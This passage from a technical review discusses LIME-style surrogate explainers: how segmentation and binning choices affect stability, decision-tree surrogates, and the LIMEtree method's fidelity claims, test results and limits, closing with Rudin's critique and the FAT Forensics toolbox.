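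| Regions | Stability | Fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift super-pixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC super-pixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Rectangles around text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain grid of 4 × 4 squares | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Telnoff and colleagues credit the gains largely to regions that match the structure of a document. But the plain grid, which ignores the text, was the most stable, and rectangles combined with fine grids were less stable than SLIC. The number of regions probably explains much of the difference in stability, since with fewer regions LIME estimates fewer coefficients from the same number of samples.

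Matching the regions to the text helped more clearly in finding a shortcut. Many documents in this data set carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier researchers found that classifiers rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text rectangles ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to super-pixels that merge the small code with the background.

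They selected the 15 documents by the result for text rectangles, so the comparison leaves out any document where only SLIC segments identified the code. The explanations based on rectangles were still probably right for many of the 15, because the earlier research also found that classifiers lose a good deal of accuracy when the codes are covered.

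## Building a different explainer: decision trees, LIMEtree and the objections

Binning and occlusion both come before LIME fits its linear model. Users can replace that model too, and in 2019 Sokol and colleagues replaced it with a decision tree. Their example uses "two moons", a synthetic data set of 1,000 points with two columns, here called x and y. The points form two interlocking crescents, one red and one blue. The black box was a random forest, and they explained its prediction for one carefully selected point.

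The linear surrogate, which estimated the probability of blue, gave x a weight of −1.10 and y a weight of 0.69. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would misclassify part of the red crescent as blue. The tree followed the boundary more closely and produced readable rules. It predicted blue where x is at most 0.265 or y is above 0.609, and red where y is at most 0.609 and x is between 0.295 and 0.528.

Sokol and colleagues go too far when they write that, because they skipped the interpretable representation, the two weights have no particular meaning. If the columns keep their original scale, the first weight means that raising x by 0.1 lowers the surrogate's estimate by 0.11. The problem is that a single slope poorly describes a boundary that bends.

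The example is weak evidence that trees are better. The authors compared the two surrogates by looking at plots and gave no fidelity scores. They also ran the linear model without binning, a setting they had criticised in the experiment by Laugel and colleagues. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019) use a similar example in *FAT Forensics* and concede that a nearly vertical line at about x = 0.25 would approximate the boundary well. Their fitted line was tilted because of where the data points lay, and they expect that different weights could correct it, although good weights are hard to find. At least part of the fault therefore lay with the samples and their weights rather than with the linear model.

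### Ranges that a tree learns

A decision tree splits features into ranges as it grows, so tabular data no longer needs a separate binning step. In 2024, Sokol and Flach tested the quality of such ranges by comparing LIME's quartile bins with tree-learnt regions on four data sets, covering wines, breast tumours, Boston house prices and diabetes.

They measured how mixed the labels were within each region. For class labels, they used Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is a class's share of the points in the region. The impurity is 0 if all the points belong to one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. For numerical labels, such as prices, they used the average squared distance from the region's mean. They then averaged these scores over all regions, giving more weight to regions with more points.

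The trees reached similar purity to quartile bins with far fewer regions. On the house prices, a tree with 80 regions was purer than the bins, whose ranges combined into 441 regions that contained data. On the diabetes data, the tree needed 224 regions to be purer than the bins with 428. The trees also did better when both methods used only data near the explained instance, with 64 regions against 337 for the house prices and 112 against 245 for diabetes.

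The test's design favoured the trees. Quartile bins ignore the labels, while a tree learns by reducing much the same impurity that Sokol and Flach measured, and the trees were scored on the data used to fit them. The diabetes data covers only 442 patients, so 224 regions hold about two patients each, and regions that small are bound to be fairly pure. Sokol and Flach also used the data sets' true labels in place of a black box's predictions. They say this does not affect the validity of the experiment. It probably doesn't change which method gives purer regions, but the experiment does not measure how well either method helps to imitate a trained model.

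Their practical advice does not depend on the size of the trees' advantage. They recommend putting range boundaries where the black box's output changes, and quartile boundaries fall there only by chance. They also see little benefit in more than three ranges per column, because only the two boundaries around the explained instance affect LIME's encoding of ones and zeros.

### How LIMEtree works

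A tree can also explain several classes at once. LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, and the resulting explanations can be hard to combine. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) illustrates this with a photo of a dog and a tennis ball. The black box gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. In LIME's three explanations, the super-pixel containing the ball counted heavily for "tennis ball" and against both breeds. The explanations left unclear how the black box told the breeds apart.

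LIMEtree, the explainer that they propose, replaces the three linear models with one tree. Each question in the tree asks whether a particular super-pixel is visible, and each leaf, or end point, holds an estimate for every class. LIMEtree starts with one level of questions and measures the error. It then fits a deeper tree, and continues until the error falls to a limit that the user has set. For several classes, the error is

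L = Σ πₓ(z) · ½ Σ_c (f_c(z) − g_c(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z)

The symbols mean the same as in LIME's formula, and c runs over the explained classes. The squared differences add up to at most 2, reached when the black box and the tree are each certain of a different class, so the factor ½ keeps the error between 0 and 1.

Each leaf normally holds the average output over all the variants that reach it. In an optional last step, LIMEtree replaces this average with the black box's output for the variant with the fewest hidden super-pixels.

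In the four-word review "not a bad film", for example, only "not" and "bad" matter to the classifier, so four versions are enough to represent all sixteen that come from keeping or removing each word. A tree limited to one split splits on whether "not" is present.

| Version | Black box | Tree with one question | Same tree, leaves overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not a bad film" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
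| "not a film" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "a bad film" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "a film" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Overwriting doubles the tree's average squared error, from 0.04 to 0.08. Before it, the tree is wrong by 0.20 on all four versions; afterwards, it is exact on two and wrong by 0.40 on the other two. Adding a second level of questions, about "bad", makes the tree exact on all four, which no linear model can be.

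The photo of the dog has eight super-pixels, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 ways to show or hide them. LIMEtree can query the black box on all 256, which removes the randomness of sampling. Sokol and Flach prefer this to fixing the random seed, which in their view gives only an illusion of stability. Using all 256 variants would benefit a linear model just as much.

The method is practical only with few super-pixels, since each one doubles the number of variants. Twenty would require more than a million queries. Sokol and Flach kept to eight super-pixels in their example by merging groups of smaller ones that a user had selected.

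### What "full fidelity" covers

Sokol and Flach say LIMEtree can achieve "full fidelity", a phrase they use for two different guarantees. For a tree with overwritten leaves, it means that the tree matches the black box exactly on one picture per leaf. A tree with two levels of questions has four leaves, so the guarantee covers 4 of the 256 pictures. The tree's rules are based on these four, as are its counterfactuals, such as "if this patch were hidden, the prediction would be different". The tree may still be wrong about any of the other 252 pictures, and Sokol and Flach suggest querying the black box directly about those.

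The second guarantee covers every picture, but the tree must have a separate leaf for each one. With eight super-pixels, the tree has eight levels of questions and 256 leaves, which form a complete table of the black box's outputs. Few people could read it as a diagram, but a program can search it, for example to find the smallest change that leads to another class.

The dog photo shows how much a small tree can miss. One leaf of a two-level tree held all the pictures in which the ball was hidden and the dog's face was visible, and its estimates for the two breeds were almost equal. But the black box gave "golden retriever" 97% when only the ball was hidden. The leaf had averaged this picture with 63 others in which more of the photo was missing. Overwriting would correct the estimate for this picture.

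Sokol and Flach acknowledge that both guarantees hold only for the chosen regions and the colour used to hide them. When they painted over both the ball and a patch of the dog in black, the black box again predicted "tennis ball", with a probability of 94%. It may have detected traces of the ball in neighbouring super-pixels or reacted to the black patches themselves. A fully grown tree reproduces the 94% exactly but does not show which explanation is right.

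### LIMEtree compared with LIME

The published version, *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025), reports tests on three image datasets and two tabular datasets. The figures below are errors for the black box's three most likely classes together, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | LIME | Tree | Tree with overwritten leaves | Fully grown tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
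| CIFAR-10 images | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Wine measurements | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 | 0.008 |
| Forest cover types | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.007 |

The trees in the second column had 66% of the maximum depth, while the overwritten trees had 75% for images and the full depth for tables. LIME could use every feature, and it hid super-pixels by colouring them black rather than their average colour, so the methods compared differ mainly in their surrogate model. For images, both methods learnt from all the variants, so there were no unseen pictures on which a tree could do worse.

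Sokol and Flach describe the ordinary tree as more faithful than LIME at two-thirds of its complexity. But they compare the tree's depth with the number of coefficients in a linear model, which understates the tree's complexity. With eight super-pixels, a tree five levels deep can have 32 leaves with three estimates each, or 96 numbers, while LIME's three linear models would have 24 coefficients in total, excluding constant terms. The tree imitates the black box better partly because it can store more numbers.

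Overwriting the leaves does little harm with images but makes the tree much less accurate on tables, with 18 times LIME's error on the wine data. Binning is many-to-one, so the output for one reconstructed row can be a poor estimate for the rest of the leaf, and even a fully grown tree keeps some error on tables. Users can instead fit the tree to the original columns, where it can come close to the black box but isn't guaranteed to match it exactly.

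A pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning, gives a first idea of how useful the explanations are. The participants saw pictures divided into three parts, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, with explanations of six predictions. LIME presented these in six charts and LIMEtree in one tree. The participants then answered questions such as how the cat's presence affected the model's confidence that there was a dog.

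The eight participants answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, but all of them rated LIMEtree's explanations difficult or very difficult to use and LIME's easy or very easy. Sokol and Flach suspect that LIME made people overconfident. That is possible, but eight people are too few to settle it, and they received a tutorial on reading the tree. The tree had only three parts, about as few as a useful one can have. Sokol and Flach expect software to extract the answers from larger trees, but they have yet to test this on users.

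### Whether people should build their own explainers

LIMEtree is a good example of what bLIMEy recommends, because it changes the surrogate model to suit a particular kind of question. It also shows how much a reader needs to know about a custom explainer. Its algorithm takes the explained instance and classes, the black box, the rule for recoding the instance and reversing the code, the number of samples, the distance measure, the weighting, the maximum depth and the acceptable error. A full specification would state all of these. For images, it would include the boundaries of the super-pixels and the colour that hides them, and for tables, the ranges and the number of samples in each cell, which can reverse the sign of a coefficient. It would also give the surrogate model's fidelity and the inputs used to measure it.

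Such a specification is easy to leave incomplete. *LIMETREE* describes the width of the weighting as the optimal value, found by experiment for each data set, but does not explain what made it optimal. The published code makes it possible to check.

More settings also make it easier to get a convenient answer. A lender could try several sets of ranges and publish the one that makes a sensitive feature look harmless. Sokol and Flach accept that small changes in the settings can produce opposite explanations. They recommend validating each part separately, as in their own tests of ranges and occlusion colours, instead of judging only the finished explainer. They cite a 2024 paper by Sokol and Vogt that argues for this.

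Validating the parts can expose a bad choice, but it may leave many acceptable ones. Sokol and Flach's test of occlusion colours found evidence against only the average colour. The others can lead to very different explanations, so someone looking for a particular answer could still choose among them. Parts can also fail in combination, as overwritten leaves do with binned columns. Users could reduce the risk of cherry-picking by fixing the settings before they see any explanation, or by showing the explanation under several settings. One advantage of a default is that the person with an interest in the answer did not choose it.

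Local surrogates also have no agreed goal. Sokol and colleagues named three competing aims in 2019, and the tests of LIMEtree mainly address one, imitating the black box near the explained instance. Even that aim is open to interpretation. In the film example, the ordinary one-question tree is better on average across the review's variants, while the overwritten tree is exact for the review that a person actually wrote, so the better tree depends on which of these the reader is asking about.

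The most fundamental objection comes from Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argued this partly because an explanation added afterwards may not reflect what the black box really does. Sokol and Flach present full fidelity as an answer to this concern, and it is a good answer for the outputs of a fixed set of variants. But *LIMETREE* also cites Rudin for the point that a good explanation shows how a model uses information as well as which information it uses. A table of 256 outputs shows what happens when patches are removed, but not how the black box produces those outputs.

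The guarantee also does not cover tables, where Rudin's alternative is easiest to adopt. It holds for images and text, for which simple, readable models are hard to build. For tables, LIMEtree can only approximate the black box, and an organisation could use a readable model from the start because people can often understand the columns. *LIMETREE* describes generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each column, as powerful, transparent and popular in high-stakes settings. The case for a surrogate explainer is stronger when the black box is already in use and the person who wants an explanation cannot replace it. Sokol and Flach come close to Rudin's view of the dangers, warning in 2024 that stock explainers "may cause more harm than good" if nobody adapts them to the problem.

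### Software and use

Sokol and colleagues implemented bLIMEy in FAT Forensics, a free Python toolbox whose licence permits commercial use. The toolbox splits a surrogate explainer into six steps, from recoding the input to extracting the explanation, and users can choose the method for each step. It also includes methods for checking fairness and robustness, some of which share components with the explainers. The first version focused on tabular data.

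Sokol and Flach later used the toolbox to study interpretable representations and to build LIMEtree. This shows that the toolbox can support new explainers, although both men had also worked on bLIMEy. Other researchers had started replacing LIME's linear model without the toolbox. *LIMETREE* describes a 2018 method by van der Waa and colleagues that fits a local tree to contrast one class with all the others, and a 2019 method by Shi and colleagues that explains images with a shallow regression tree.

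Even so, the 2025 tests compared LIMEtree only with LIME. Sokol and Flach attribute this to a general lack of explainers that cover several classes or give users direct access to the surrogate model.
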